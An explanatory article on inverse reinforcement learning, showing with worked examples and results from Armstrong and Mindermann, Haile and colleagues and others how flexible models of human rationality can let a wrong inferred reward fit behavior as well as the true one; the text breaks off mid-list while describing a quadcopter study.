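# How flexible models of human rationality can hide a wrong reward behind a better fit

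## Inferring values from behavior: reward, rationality model and fit

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a branch of machine learning that infers values from behavior. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function, which assigns a number to each state, action or outcome, and searches for behavior that collects as much reward as possible. IRL starts from the behavior of a person, animal or machine and searches for a reward function that would account for it. Researchers use it to study animals, train robots from demonstrations and predict what people will do. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) describe the largest published application they know of, a model of travelers' route preferences with 360 million parameters, based on 110 million trips in Google Maps.

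A reward function alone can't predict what people do, because they slip, forget and misjudge. Every IRL method therefore also needs a rationality model, which turns a reward function into probabilities of actions, including mistakes. Researchers often fix this model in advance. If they instead fit it to the same behavior as the reward, a flexible enough model can account for behavior that a wrong reward doesn't explain, so predictions can improve while the inferred values stay wrong or get worse.

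### States, actions and choices

Suppose a commuter goes to work each morning by bicycle or by train. The state is whatever matters for what happens next, such as the commuter's location, the time and the weather. The actions are the commuter's options in that state. The dynamics give the probability of each next state after each action (the train may run late). A policy gives the probability of each action in each state, so it completely describes the commuter's habits.

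Suppose that on a dry morning cycling is worth 0.85 more to this commuter than the train, in arbitrary units. A perfect optimizer would cycle every dry morning. The most common way to allow for less than perfection is the softmax rule, also called Boltzmann rationality:

P(a) = exp(β·R(a)) / Σ exp(β·R(a′))

The sum runs over all the available options, and β is the inverse temperature, which sets how closely choices follow reward. The probability of cycling is 0.5 at β = 0, 0.70 at β = 1 and 0.93 at β = 3, and it approaches 1 as β grows. Only the product of β and R enters the formula, so doubling every reward and halving β leaves every probability unchanged. Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, therefore set the temperature to 1 and measure rewards in the resulting units.

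Most tasks take several steps, and then the immediate reward is the wrong thing to put in the exponent. Catching a train is worth little in itself; it is worth something because of where it leads. The rule for sequential tasks replaces R(a) with an action value Q(s,a), the reward expected from taking action a in state s and continuing well from there, with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

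P(a | s) ∝ exp(β·Q(s,a))

A rationality model of this kind, which has to work out a course of action, is called a planner. "Continuing well" means different things in different planners. A "hard" Q assumes that the agent will take the best action at every later step, so any randomness in the current choice counts as error. A "soft" Q includes the randomness of later choices in the value of the current one. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, motivate something like the soft version with a traveler who picks a direct train over a slightly faster route with several connections, any of which might go wrong.

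Economists derived the same formula from a different assumption. In their dynamic discrete choice models, a person always picks the best option, but only that person can see part of what makes each option attractive that day. If these hidden factors follow a particular bell-like distribution (the Gumbel), the choices look random to an outsider, with exactly the softmax probabilities. Rawat and Rust show that this model is mathematically almost the same as maximum causal entropy IRL, the standard "soft" version. But the two fields interpret it differently. A low β can describe a commuter who often errs, or one who never errs and has reasons that the researcher did not record, and the formula is the same in both cases.

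### What a good fit measures

To score a candidate reward, researchers add up the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to the actions the person took. This total, the log-likelihood, is zero for perfect prediction and more negative for worse prediction. *Reconstructing Fraudulent Strategies in Online Payments via Interpretable Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines reward learning as a search for the reward parameters that maximize this total.

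The score belongs to a reward and a rationality model together. Suppose the commuter cycles on seven dry mornings out of ten:

| Reward | β | Probability of cycling | Log-likelihood of the ten choices |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bicycle ahead by 0.85 | 1 | 0.70 | −6.11 |
| Bicycle ahead by 0.85 | 3 | 0.93 | −8.40 |
| Train ahead by 0.85 | 1 | 0.30 | −9.51 |
| Train ahead by 0.85 | 0 | 0.50 | −6.93 |

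At β = 1, the correct reward fits much better than the backward reward. But the backward reward with β = 0 fits better than the correct reward with β = 3. Someone who compared only those two fits would pick the wrong values and couldn't detect the mistake from the likelihood.

Fitting is easiest to understand when the reward is a weighted sum of features, such as minutes traveled and money spent. Rawat and Rust explain that the gradient of the log-likelihood is then the difference between the feature totals in the data and the expected totals under the model. The fit stops improving when these totals match, and features left out of the reward play no part in the comparison.

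A model can also score well by memorizing quirks of its data. Researchers usually guard against this with held-out likelihood, the probability that a fitted model gives to behavior left out of the fitting. Sheng, Zhu and Boedecker (2026), in *Probabilistic Recurrent Intention Switching Model*, compared models of ten thirsty mice in a labyrinth this way, fitting on four fifths of the data and testing on the rest in rotation. Their model scored −0.65 against −0.73 for a rival. If these are average log-likelihoods per step, as their size suggests, their model gave the mouse's actual move a typical probability of about 0.52, compared with 0.48 for the rival. This is good evidence about prediction but can't be direct evidence about the reward, since nobody has the mouse's true reward to compare with.

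Regret measures what the inferred reward is worth as a guide to action. Zhou and Li (2024), in *Rethinking Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write it as

Regret(π, r) = max over π′ of U_r(π′) − U_r(π)

where U_r(π) is the total reward r that policy π collects on average. To judge an inferred reward, r must be the true reward and π the policy that the inferred one recommends. The regret is then the true value lost by acting on the wrong numbers. Skalse and Abate scale it by the gap between the best and the worst policy, so that it does not depend on the units of the reward.

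Likelihood and regret can rank rewards differently because they weigh situations differently. Suppose one morning in a hundred is icy, and cycling on ice is worth −50 to the commuter, who always takes the train on those days. A reward fitted without ice, with β = 1, predicts dry mornings as well as the true reward does, but gives the train a probability of 0.30 on icy ones. Averaged over all mornings, the held-out log-likelihood falls from −0.605 to −0.617, a difference that is easy to miss in a modest sample. Yet anyone who acts on this reward cycles on ice and loses an average of 0.5 per morning out of the 0.84 that the best policy would earn. Conversely, a reward that puts the bicycle ahead by 0.1 instead of 0.85 predicts noticeably worse at β = 1 but causes no regret on dry mornings, because it still ranks cycling first.

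Sheng and colleagues also ran a simulation in which they knew the true reward, so they could measure both held-out likelihood and expected value difference (a close relative of regret). A simulated agent crossed a small grid toward a goal and became more likely to give up each time it met a barrier. Their model did best on both measures. A rival model with no memory of past barriers came close in likelihood, but did worse on expected value difference for the part of the behavior where the agent had given up. Comparing likelihoods therefore identified the better model here, but understated how far behind the rival was.

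### Which differences between rewards matter

An inferred reward can differ numerically from the true one and still rank policies the same way. Multiplying every reward by the same positive constant preserves the ranking. Adding a constant to the reward at every step also preserves it if the task continues indefinitely. If the person can end the task early, however, a positive constant favors staying longer and a negative one favors leaving sooner.

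Potential-based shaping is less obvious. Pick any function Φ that assigns a number to each state, and replace the reward for moving from s to s′ by

R′(s,a,s′) = R(s,a,s′) + γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

If Φ is high at the station, shaping adds reward when the commuter arrives there and subtracts it when they leave. Over a whole journey, these discounted changes cancel except for −Φ at the starting state, which is the same for every plan. Skalse and Abate prove that two rewards rank all policies identically exactly when they differ only by positive scaling, shaping, and shifts of reward among an action's possible outcomes that leave its average unchanged. The numerical distance between two rewards is therefore a poor measure of how differently they rank policies. Multiplying a reward by 100 moves it far from the original without changing the ranking. A tiny reward is also numerically close to its negative,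 even though the two rank every pair of policies in opposite order.

The guarantee holds for fixed dynamics. In the form above, the shaping term depends on the state that the person actually reaches, so it cancels under any dynamics. But many methods fit a reward that depends only on the state and the action. Any shaping in such a reward is averaged over the original dynamics, so it no longer cancels when the dynamics change.

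Rawat and Rust give an extreme case, in which the reward is set equal to the logarithm of the observed choice probabilities, log π(a | s). This reward fits the behavior perfectly, but it is a shaped copy of the true one that includes the future value of each state. Van der Laan and colleagues show that it still gives correct differences in value between policies, as long as the environment stays the same. If the environment changes, for example because a bridge on the commuter's route closes, planning with this reward can produce the wrong detour.

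The reward that leaves out ice is still wrong. Rescaling or shaping can't turn it into the true reward, because the two rewards make different actions best.

### Two ways to be wrong, and why researchers add flexibility

The reward is misspecified when no reward the model allows matches what the person values. If the only features are travel time and cost, no choice of weights can express a commuter's fear of falling on ice. The rationality model is misspecified when it wrongly describes how the person's values lead to actions. For example, the commuter might wrongly believe that the early train never runs on time, while the model assumes accurate beliefs and random mistakes.

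The damage from the second kind of error depends on its form. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) studied which errors in a softmax model are harmless given unlimited data. A wrong β is harmless because the inferred reward still ranks all policies correctly. No other error in the rationality model has that guarantee. A weaker guarantee covers more errors: the inferred reward keeps the right optimal policies as long as the best action in each state is also the one the person takes most often. These results assume that the true reward is among those the model allows, which is not the case with ice off the list. Skalse and Abate (2024) also showed that even mild errors in the assumed discount factor or dynamics can produce very large errors in the reward.

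In the data, the two kinds of misspecification look alike: the person does something to which the model gave a low probability. The commuter's icy train rides might reflect a missing feature or erratic behavior in winter, and behavior alone cannot in general settle which. A researcher who wants a better fit without touching the reward can loosen the rationality model in several ways:

- One learned temperature: a single β for all the data, estimated along with the reward.
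- Situation-dependent noise: an inverse temperature β(s) that may differ between states, queries or people, and so could drop on icy mornings only.
- A learned bias model: systematic errors such as short-sightedness or false beliefs, estimated from behavior.

A flexible model of rationality is useful because people make errors, and make more of them in some situations than in others. Zhu, Peterson and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Complexity of Human Strategic Decision-Making with Machine Learning*, collected 93,460 decisions from 4,900 people in 2,416 two-player games with money payoffs. They scored each model on a scale where 0% is random guessing and 100% is the accuracy of a neural network trained to predict the choices directly. Perfectly rational play (the Nash equilibrium) scored 24%. A model with limited foresight, risk aversion and one noise level for all games scored 82%.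 Letting a neural network set the player's noise and the player's beliefs about the opponent's noise separately for each game raised the score to 96%.

The extra noise captured real differences in how complex the games were for people. Zhu and colleagues built an index of complexity from the features of games where the model estimated more noise, and tested it on 500 new games with new participants. People took longer over the games that scored as more complex, and were less sure they had chosen well. The correlations were modest, 0.23 and 0.24, but response times and confidence are measured separately from the choices themselves.

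In this study, unlike in most IRL, the experimenters set the payoffs, so most of the reward was known before anyone fitted the noise. Even so, the reward and the noise were not cleanly separated. The complexity index depends partly on how unequal the payoffs are between the two players. Unequal games may be harder to think through, but the model's utility function covers only the player's own money. If some participants cared about fairness, their choices would have departed from the model's predictions in those same games, and their concern for fairness could have been fitted as noise.

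## Why added flexibility can hide a wrong reward

In the games that Zhu and colleagues studied, a concern for fairness may have ended up in the estimated noise. The same problem could arise in other settings, because the basic argument rests on only three premises, and none of them requires scarce data or unusually irrational people.

1. Data score a pair of reward and rationality model, never the reward alone.
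2. Enlarging the set of rationality models can only raise the best likelihood that each reward can reach.
3. Given unlimited data, no pair can beat one that predicts the person's actual choice probabilities. If the true reward already does this with the old set of models, it has nothing to gain from a larger set.

It follows that the gap in likelihood between the true reward and any wrong one can only shrink.

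### The steps of the argument

The commuter's choices on ten dry mornings illustrated the first premise. To compare rewards, a researcher has to decide which rationality model each one gets, and the usual practice is to give each reward the model that suits it best. Write L*(R, M) for the highest log-likelihood that reward R reaches with any model in the set M. If a larger set M′ contains everything in M, then

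L*(R, M′) ≥ L*(R, M) for every reward R,

because the old best model is still available. This holds for the true reward, for a slightly wrong one and for a backward one. If the true reward was already at the ceiling, its score stays put while the others rise or stay where they were. Once M′ includes a model that turns a wrong reward into exactly the observed behavior, the gap is zero. From then on the data cannot choose between the two rewards, and something else does, such as the researcher's prior or the point where the optimizer happened to start.

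Bayesian methods are a partial exception to the second premise. They average over rationality models instead of picking the best one, and the average fit can fall when models are added. But the average depends on how plausible each model was judged to be beforehand, so the ranking of rewards partly depends on that judgment.

When the reward is misspecified, a poor fit is useful because it lets the researcher see that something is missing. A more flexible rationality model can remove the misfit without adding the missing feature.

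### Two routes

Suppose a driver repeatedly chooses between a quick route and a scenic one. The quick route saves 1 unit of time. The scenery it gives up is worth 0 at night (situation A), 0.75 on gray days (B) and 1.5 on clear days (C). The quick route is therefore better by 1 in A and by 0.25 in B, but worse by 0.5 in C. If the driver follows the softmax rule with β = 2, they take the quick route with probability 0.881 in A, 0.622 in B and 0.269 in C.

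A researcher who never recorded the scenery tries a reward that counts only time, so the quick route scores 1 higher than the other in every situation. The table gives the mean log loss on A and B, assuming that both situations are equally common and that data is unlimited. Log loss is the negative average log-likelihood per choice, so lower is better, and guessing at even odds scores 0.693.

| Rationality model | Right reward | Time-only reward |
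| --- | --- | --- |
| β fixed at 1 | 0.551 | 0.562 |
| One fitted β | 0.514 (β = 2) | 0.561 (β ≈ 1.11) |
| Separate β for A and B | 0.514 (β = 2 in both) | 0.514 (β = 2 and 0.5) |

With one fitted β, the time-only reward has to predict the same probability in both situations. Its best prediction is the average, 0.752, which is too low at night and too high on gray days, so its loss is noticeably higher than the right reward's. With a separate β for each situation, the time-only reward reproduces both probabilities exactly when β is 2 at night and 0.5 on gray days. The driver's taste for scenery then looks like carelessness in gray weather. This fit also predicts much better than the right reward does with β wrongly fixed at 1, so a researcher who compared those two fits would choose the wrong reward.

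The mistake is harmless in A and B, where the quick route is best under both rewards. But on a clear day, anyone who relies on the time-only reward takes the quick route and loses 0.5 per trip.

### When flexibility favors the true reward

The third premise is strong because it requires that the true reward fit perfectly under the old rationality model. If it didn't, a larger set of models could also improve the true reward's fit, possibly by more than it improves the fit of rival rewards.

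In the route example, fitting a single β helps to find the right reward, but fitting a separate β for each situation makes the right reward and the time-only reward indistinguishable. With β fixed at 1, the right reward's loss is only about 0.01 lower than the time-only reward's. Fitting β widens the gap to almost 0.05, because the wrong noise level had been raising the right reward's loss, while the time-only reward gains almost nothing from changing it. With β fixed at 0.5, the right reward has a loss of 0.607 against 0.598 for the time-only reward, so the wrong reward fits better unless β is fitted too.

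In 2017, the machine learning researchers Steinhardt and Evans gave a well-known example in which a learned bias helps. Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task, such as writing a paper. Working carries a penalty of 1 unit, finishing brings a reward R, and each day of delay carries a tiny penalty. She relaxes for eight days and does the work on the last one. The researcher has to infer R.

One of the two models treats Alice as optimal apart from softmax noise of unknown size. An optimal agent would do the task on the first day or never, so each day of waiting counts as evidence that she doesn't care about it. After six days, the model assigns very high probability to R being too small to make the work worthwhile. When she then finishes the task, the estimate of R jumps back to roughly where it was before any data, because high noise now best explains the whole sequence, and noisy behavior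 carries little information about R.

The other model also allows hyperbolic discounting, a bias that gives extra weight to whatever is immediate, so that working tomorrow always looks better than working today. This model never assigns a high probability to Alice not caring, because it predicts that some people who care a lot will procrastinate.

In this example, noise accounts for the misfit, and a richer rationality model keeps a high R plausible. But that model includes the bias Steinhardt and Evans had in mind when they invented Alice's behavior. A researcher with real data doesn't know in advance whether an extra parameter describes a bias the person has or a value the reward omits, and the parameter can improve the likelihood equally in both cases.

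### Why held-out data do not catch the mistake

One could object that held-out likelihood would reveal the mistake. If the wrong reward scored well because the rationality model was too flexible, its score should drop sharply on new observations.

The time-only reward with β = 2 and β = 0.5 gives the driver's true choice probabilities in A and B, so its expected loss on the next million trips through those situations is 0.514, the same as that of the right reward. More data would help with overfitting, in which a model fits quirks of its sample, but here they only make the tie more exact.

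Data from a new kind of situation can do better, but how much better depends on the rationality model. Add the clear days, again with all situations equally common:

| Reward and rationality model | Mean log loss on A, B and C |
| --- | --- |
| Right reward, one β | 0.537 |
| Time only, one fitted β | 0.677 |
| Time only, β(s) of at least 0 | 0.574 |
| Time only, β(s) of either sign | 0.537 |

On clear days the driver usually takes the slower route. If β can't be negative, the time-only reward can't predict this, because the model must then give the higher-reward option a probability of at least one half. Its best fit is β = 0, which makes both routes equally likely, so the misfit stays visible. On average, about 27 clear-day trips would favor the right reward by odds of 20 to 1. If β can be negative, the misfit disappears again. With β = −1, the model describes a driver who wants to save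 time but tends to take the slower route in good weather. This description is implausible, but its predictions are perfect, so no amount of data on these choices can count against it.

When no model fits perfectly, a small error in the rationality model can also make a wrong reward fit better than the right one. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who spends 99 days on a boring task to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99% of the days correctly. A model with the right goal could predict all of them if it also described the person's planning correctly. If it misjudges the planning and gets one day in fifty wrong, its accuracy is 98%, lower than that of the model with the wrong reward.

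Steinhardt and Evans expect the boring-task model to fail eventually, for example when the person takes a new shortcut to the goal. Their harder case is Bob, a long-term smoker who would keep smoking even if an effective treatment existed, perhaps because he is in denial about the health effects or thinks he would relapse anyway. The theory that Bob values smoking and the theory that he is addicted and doesn't value it both make accurate predictions across a wide range of hypothetical situations. People choose between these theories using what they know about addiction, and testing predictions, even varied ones, doesn't provide that knowledge.

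In 2015, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano isolated this difficulty by assuming unlimited computation and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. The task, which he called the "easy goal inference problem", is to find any reasonable approximation to what that person wants. He argued that it was far from solved. Because the table already contains everything the person would do, predictive accuracy can't guide the search.

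Christiano's explanation was that a perfectly accurate model of a person leads only to perfect imitation of that person. To do better than the person, a system needs to know which parts of the behavior are mistakes, and only the error model provides that information. He therefore called the error model "the main affair". He thought a simple error model could be good enough for narrow tasks, such as driving from one place to another, but doubted that this would carry over to designing a city or running a company.

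### Any reward can explain any behavior

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved theorems that formalize this worry. In their setup, a planner is any function that takes a reward and returns a policy, which here is a rule that picks one action in each state. A planner and a reward are compatible with a person if the planner, given that reward, returns the person's policy. They assume that the researcher knows this policy completely.

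For every policy and every reward, there is a planner that makes the two compatible. One example is a planner that ignores the reward it is given and always returns the person's policy. Because this planner is compatible with any reward, behavior alone can't rule out any reward.

That leaves open how much harm the ignorance does. Armstrong and Mindermann answer with a bound that Everitt and colleagues had proved for corrupted reward signals: whatever policy an assistant follows, some reward makes its regret at least half of the largest regret possible. A reward and its negative are enough to see why. Let V(π) be the value of the assistant's policy π under reward R. Its value under −R is then −V(π). Adding the two regrets gives

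[max V − V(π)] + [V(π) − min V] = max V − min V,

where the maximum and minimum run over all policies. The assistant's own policy has dropped out. The two regrets always add up to the whole distance between the best and the worst policy, so at least one of them is half of that distance or more. Since both rewards are compatible with everything the person does, the assistant can't find out which one to worry about.

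The familiar ambiguities in IRL are milder than the one an unrestricted planner creates. Rescaling the reward is harmless, and researchers can often resolve the others by watching a person in environments with different dynamics. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that new environments may not help when the planner is unrestricted, because it can behave differently in each one.

### Why simplicity does not settle it

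Explaining behavior with a planner that ignores its input seems like cheating, and a natural response is to prefer simpler explanations, which partly works in the route example. On A and B alone, the right reward needs two fitted numbers, one for time and one for scenery (β can be folded into both). The time-only reward also needs two, one β for each situation. With C added, the right reward still needs two numbers, but the time-only reward needs three. A penalty on extra parameters would then favor the right reward, but only if someone had recorded the scenery.

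Armstrong and Mindermann show why this doesn't work in general. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces an object in a given programming language. Then they construct three pairs that fit any policy π:

| Planner | Reward | What acting on the reward leads to |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always returns π, whatever the reward | Zero everywhere | Anything, since every policy is equally good |
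| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for doing what π does, 0 otherwise | A copy of the person, mistakes included |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for doing what π does, 0 otherwise | Never doing what the person does |

The greedy pair is a close relative of the reward log π(a | s) that Rawat and Rust discuss.

These degenerate pairs are about as simple as a compatible pair can be, with a length at most a small constant above the minimum. A short program can recover the policy from any compatible pair by running the planner on the reward, so no pair can be much simpler than the policy. Each degenerate pair adds only a little code to the policy, such as a search for the largest number or a function that returns zero.

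The same reasoning applies to a pair that doesn't look degenerate. Suppose a thoughtful observer would accept a description of a person with sensible values and realistic biases. If the sign of the reward is reversed, and the planner reverses it back before using it, the new pair predicts exactly the same behavior. Its program differs in length by at most a small constant, but its reward is the opposite of what the person wants.

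Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that the strength of this argument depends on the programming language. The length of the shortest program for an object can differ between two languages by an arbitrarily large amount, and one could invent a language in which the sensible pair is a single character and every other pair is extremely long. Their propositions therefore apply only to "reasonable" languages, in which a few basic operations, such as negating a reward or applying a planner to it, add at most c bits. Which languages count as reasonable in general is a long-standing open question. But someone who chose a language because it makes the sensible pair short would already have decided which pair is sensible.

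The constant c can matter because a standard simplicity prior halves the weight of an explanation for every extra bit, so a 10-bit difference gives odds of about 1,000 to 1. The prior can therefore strongly favor one pair over another of "comparable complexity". But that preference comes entirely from the language and could favor either pair. Since all compatible pairs predict the same behavior, no observation will change the odds between them.

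Their further claim, that the sensible pair is clearly more complex than the simplest ones, is a conjecture. The argument for it is that a sensible pair must specify many details that the policy leaves open. In experiments on anchoring, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. A full account must include the size of the bias in every such case. Human judgments about what counts as irrational also vary between cultures, between individuals and within one person over time, which suggests that much of this detail is a matter of choice.

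This argument is weaker than the proofs. It shows that the sensible pair is complicated, but not that it is more complicated than the shortest program for the policy. The policy comes from a human brain, so that program is presumably very complicated too. If it worked by representing values and pursuing them imperfectly, the sensible pair could be about as short as any. The degenerate pairs and the sign-reversed pair would still be within the constant, so the theorems would be unaffected.

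Armstrong and Mindermann also consider some fixes. Counting running time as well as program length doesn't remove the planner that ignores the reward, because it runs as fast as the policy. Under an extra assumption, the other two pairs also remain. Limiting the complexity of only the reward or only the planner fails because the degenerate pairs include both a trivial reward and trivial planners. Requiring the reward and planner to be about equally complex excludes all three pairs but allows mixtures, such as a planner that ignores the reward in half of the states and is greedy in the rest.

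They think "normative assumptions" are needed. These are assumptions about which rewards are likely, or about what counts as roughly rational, that don't come from observing behavior. People must already share some of them, since they often agree about what others want and when others are making mistakes. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) starts from the same impossibility result and proposes using tasks with known rewards as a source of outside information.

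### Ordinary-looking noise is enough

Everyone who fits a planner restricts which functions it can be. A result from economics shows that even restrictions that look quite demanding can leave the reward completely undetermined.

Quantal response equilibrium is a theory of games due to McKelvey and Palfrey. In it, each player adds a random error to the payoff of every option, picks whichever option then looks best, and correctly anticipates how often the others will choose each of their options. The theory fitted laboratory data so well that some economists recommended it as the new benchmark in place of Nash equilibrium. In *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007) asked how impressive this fit was. Nash equilibrium is the special case with no errors, so adding errors and fitting their size could only improve the fit.

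For any finite game with fixed payoffs, and any choice probabilities that give every option some chance, there are errors that average zero, are independent across options, and make those probabilities an equilibrium. The same is true if the errors must have the same distribution for every option but need not be independent. A perfect fit in a single game is therefore no evidence for the theory unless the researcher restricts the errors further.

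With two options the construction is short. Suppose the fixed payoffs put option 2 ahead of option 1 by H, and the player nevertheless chooses option 1 with probability q. Choose a number α between H and 2H, and give option 1 the error

+α with probability q, and −α·q/(1 − q) with probability 1 − q.

This error averages zero. Option 2 has an error of +b or −b with equal probability, where b is smaller than both H and α − H. When option 1's error is positive, it exceeds the deficit H by more than b, so the player chooses option 1. When option 1's error is negative, option 1 falls further behind, and option 2's error is too small to close the gap. The player therefore chooses option 1 with probability exactly q.

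The proof also covers a single person choosing alone, so it applies to the driver on clear days. Under the time-only reward, the quick route is better by H = 1, but the driver takes the scenic one with probability 0.731. If α = 1.2 and b = 0.1, the error on the scenic route is +1.2 with probability 0.731 and −3.26 with probability 0.269. With these errors, the time-only reward predicts the driver's choice probabilities exactly, which it could not do with a softmax rule with β of at least 0. The errors can average zero and still produce this fit because the driver usually overrates the scenic route a little and occasionally underrates it a lot.

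Even if the two errors must have the same distribution, a model can still make the scenic route the usual choice by making one error depend on the other. For example, suppose the quick route's error is uniformly distributed between −2.05 and 2.05. The scenic route's error is that number plus 1.1, minus 4.1 whenever the sum exceeds 2.05. Both errors are then uniform over the same range, but the scenic route's error is 1.1 higher in about 73% of cases, which is slightly more than the quick route's lead of 1.

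Haile and colleagues conclude that if every set of payoffs is compatible with every pattern of choices, then choices in a single game carry "no information whatsoever" about unknown payoffs, even under these restrictions on the errors. This matters little in laboratory games, where the experimenter sets the payoffs, but it matters in IRL, where the payoffs have to be inferred.

Berry proved in 1994 that a researcher who instead fixes the distribution of the noise can reproduce any choice probabilities by choosing the right average payoffs. So in a single choice problem, either the reward or the noise can account for all of the behavior when the other is fixed.

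The theorem doesn't apply to softmax because softmax errors are both independent and identically distributed. Options with higher payoffs must therefore be chosen more often, which is why the clear days show that the time-only reward is wrong when β can't be negative. Observing more situations doesn't by itself reveal a wrong reward, because if the errors can take a new form in every situation, the construction works in each one. Haile and colleagues therefore look for tests that compare behavior across related games and limit how the errors can change between them.

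## One learned temperature

A model with a single learned inverse temperature β is much less able to hide a wrong reward than one that lets the person's errors change form between situations, because the same β has to describe the errors in all of the data. How much it can hide depends on whether the task takes one step or several, and on what the researcher assumes about the size of the rewards.

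### β and the scale of the reward

When the reward is a weighted sum of features, one-step choices under the softmax rule depend only on the product of β and the weights. Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025), in *Blind Inverse Game Theory*, note that a highly rational player in a low-stakes game can therefore be indistinguishable from a highly irrational player in a high-stakes game. Pitis (2026), in *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality*, concludes that any claim about the right temperature is "vacuous without fixing the reward scale".

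Researchers fix the scale by convention. Suppose the data show that β times the weights is 3 for the first feature and 1 for the second. Four conventions turn this one result into four different values of β:

| Convention | Weights | β |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weights are at least 0 and sum to 1 | 0.75 and 0.25 | 4 |
| Weight vector has length 1 | 0.95 and 0.32 | 3.16 |
| First weight is 1 | 1 and 0.33 | 3 |
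| β is 1 | 3 and 1 | 1 |

All four rows predict the same choices. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026), which fits reward weights to pairwise choices, uses the convention in the top row, and Virk and colleagues use a fixed length. Even with a convention chosen, the data determine β and the weights only if the features vary independently across the observed choices. If the cheaper option is always slower by the same proportion, no number of choices will separate a taste for saving money from a tolerance for slowness. Virk and colleagues add that behavior must not be completely random, because someone who doesn't care and someone who cares but chooses blindly would both show even odds in every choice.

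Choosing the wrong scale does little harm to the inferred values. In a simulation with a true weight length of 5 and a true temperature (1/β) of 2, Virk and colleagues assumed lengths from a tenth to ten times the true length. The estimated temperature is off by the same factor as the assumed length, so assuming a length of 1 would give a temperature of 0.4 and make the players seem five times as consistent as they are. The direction of the weights determines how the players trade one feature against another, and the error in that direction stayed low throughout.

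A fitted β therefore adds flexibility only when something else fixes the scale of the reward. If the weights can grow and shrink freely, rescaling them has the same effect as changing β.

### What one β absorbs in a single choice

For any positive β, the option with the highest reward also gets the highest probability. (This is one of the axioms from which Pitis derives the softmax rule.) Lowering β brings the probabilities closer together but never reorders them.

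Suppose an office worker often walks to the printer by either a short aisle or a long one. When the floor is dry, the short aisle is worth 1 more than the long one, and the worker takes it 95% of the time, which corresponds to a β of 2.94. On one walk in five, the short aisle is wet, so it is worth 1 less than the long one and the worker takes it only 5% of the time. A researcher who never recorded the wet floor uses a reward in which the short aisle is worth 1 more on every walk.

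| Reward and β | Predicted probability of the short aisle, dry | Same, wet | Mean log loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Right reward, β = 2.94 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.199 |
| No wet floor, β kept at 2.94 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.729 |
| No wet floor, β fitted (1.21) | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.539 |

Fitting β recovers a little over a third of the fit lost by leaving out the feature. It does so by predicting more randomness on every walk, including the dry ones, where the reward was right. On wet days the model still predicts the wrong aisle. Sorting the walks by whether the floor was wet reveals both errors, as with the driver whose taste for scenery a single β could not reproduce.

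With β kept at 2.94, the reward without the wet floor predicts worse than guessing at even odds, which scores 0.693. When β is fitted, no reward can do worse than guessing, because β can fall to 0.

### Tasks with several steps

In sequential tasks β has a second role. A soft planner, which takes its own future randomness into account, values a state at

V(s) = (1/β) · log Σ exp(β·Q(s,a))

Pitis shows that this equals the average value of the actions the planner will take plus a bonus of 1/β times the entropy (a measure of randomness) of its choice. With n equally good options, the bonus is log(n)/β, so it grows as β falls and adds more value to states with more options.

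Suppose a hiker reaches a fork. The left trail leads to one route worth 1, and the right trail splits into three routes worth 0.5 each. The soft value of going right is 0.5 + log(3)/β.

| β | Soft value of left | Soft value of right | Probability of left, soft planner | Probability of left, hard planner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 1 | 0.77 | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| 2.2 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
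| 1 | 1 | 1.60 | 0.35 | 0.62 |

A hard planner, which assumes it will choose the best route later, favors the left trail at every positive β. A soft planner switches to the right trail once β falls below 2.2, although the reward hasn't changed.

When each move has only one possible outcome and there is no discounting, a soft planner gives each complete route a probability proportional to exp(β × its total reward), so β can't reorder complete routes. At β = 1, the left route is still the most likely single route, at 35% against about 22% for each of the others. The right trail is more likely overall only because it has three routes.

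This is enough to hide a wrong reward. Suppose the right-hand routes all pass a lake, and the hiker values the view at 0.65, so that each route is really worth 1.15. If the hiker is a hard planner with β = 4, they go right 65% of the time and then pick among three equally good routes at random. A researcher who left out the lake and assumed a soft planner would match these probabilities to within a tenth of a percentage point by setting β to 1. But the left trail is best under the inferred reward, and anyone who takes it for that reason loses 0.15 in true reward.

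This failure requires the researcher to be wrong about the planner as well as the lake. A soft planner who really preferred the right-hand routes would go right more than 75% of the time, and the reward without the lake can't predict a rate that high with any positive β. But the researcher may not know whether a person plans softly, and the same data lead to different conclusions depending on which planner the researcher assumes.

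The entropy bonus also depends on how the researcher counts options. Pitis gives the example of a language model choosing among eleven equally good answers, ten of which are paraphrases of each other. The softmax rule gives the paraphrases a combined probability of about 91%. Likewise, counting the three right-hand routes as one would remove the bonus for going right.

### β as confidence in the model

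If a missing feature pushes β down, a low β might be useful as a warning. β usually stands for how rational the person is, but *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) interprets it as the robot's confidence in its own model of the person.

The robot was a small quadcopter sharing a room with someone on foot. It assumed that the person was walking to a known place by the most direct path. After each step the person took, the robot updated its beliefs about which of roughly ten values β had, based on how well the step fitted that assumption. It gradually gave older steps less weight, because the model might be good at one moment and poor at the next. As β fell, the robot's prediction widened from a narrow path to many possible positions, and it planned around all of them.

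Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and replayed them to a simulated quadcopter. They compared the inferred β with fixed values of 0.05 and 10.

- When people walked straight to the known goal, inferring β did no harm to safety or speed.
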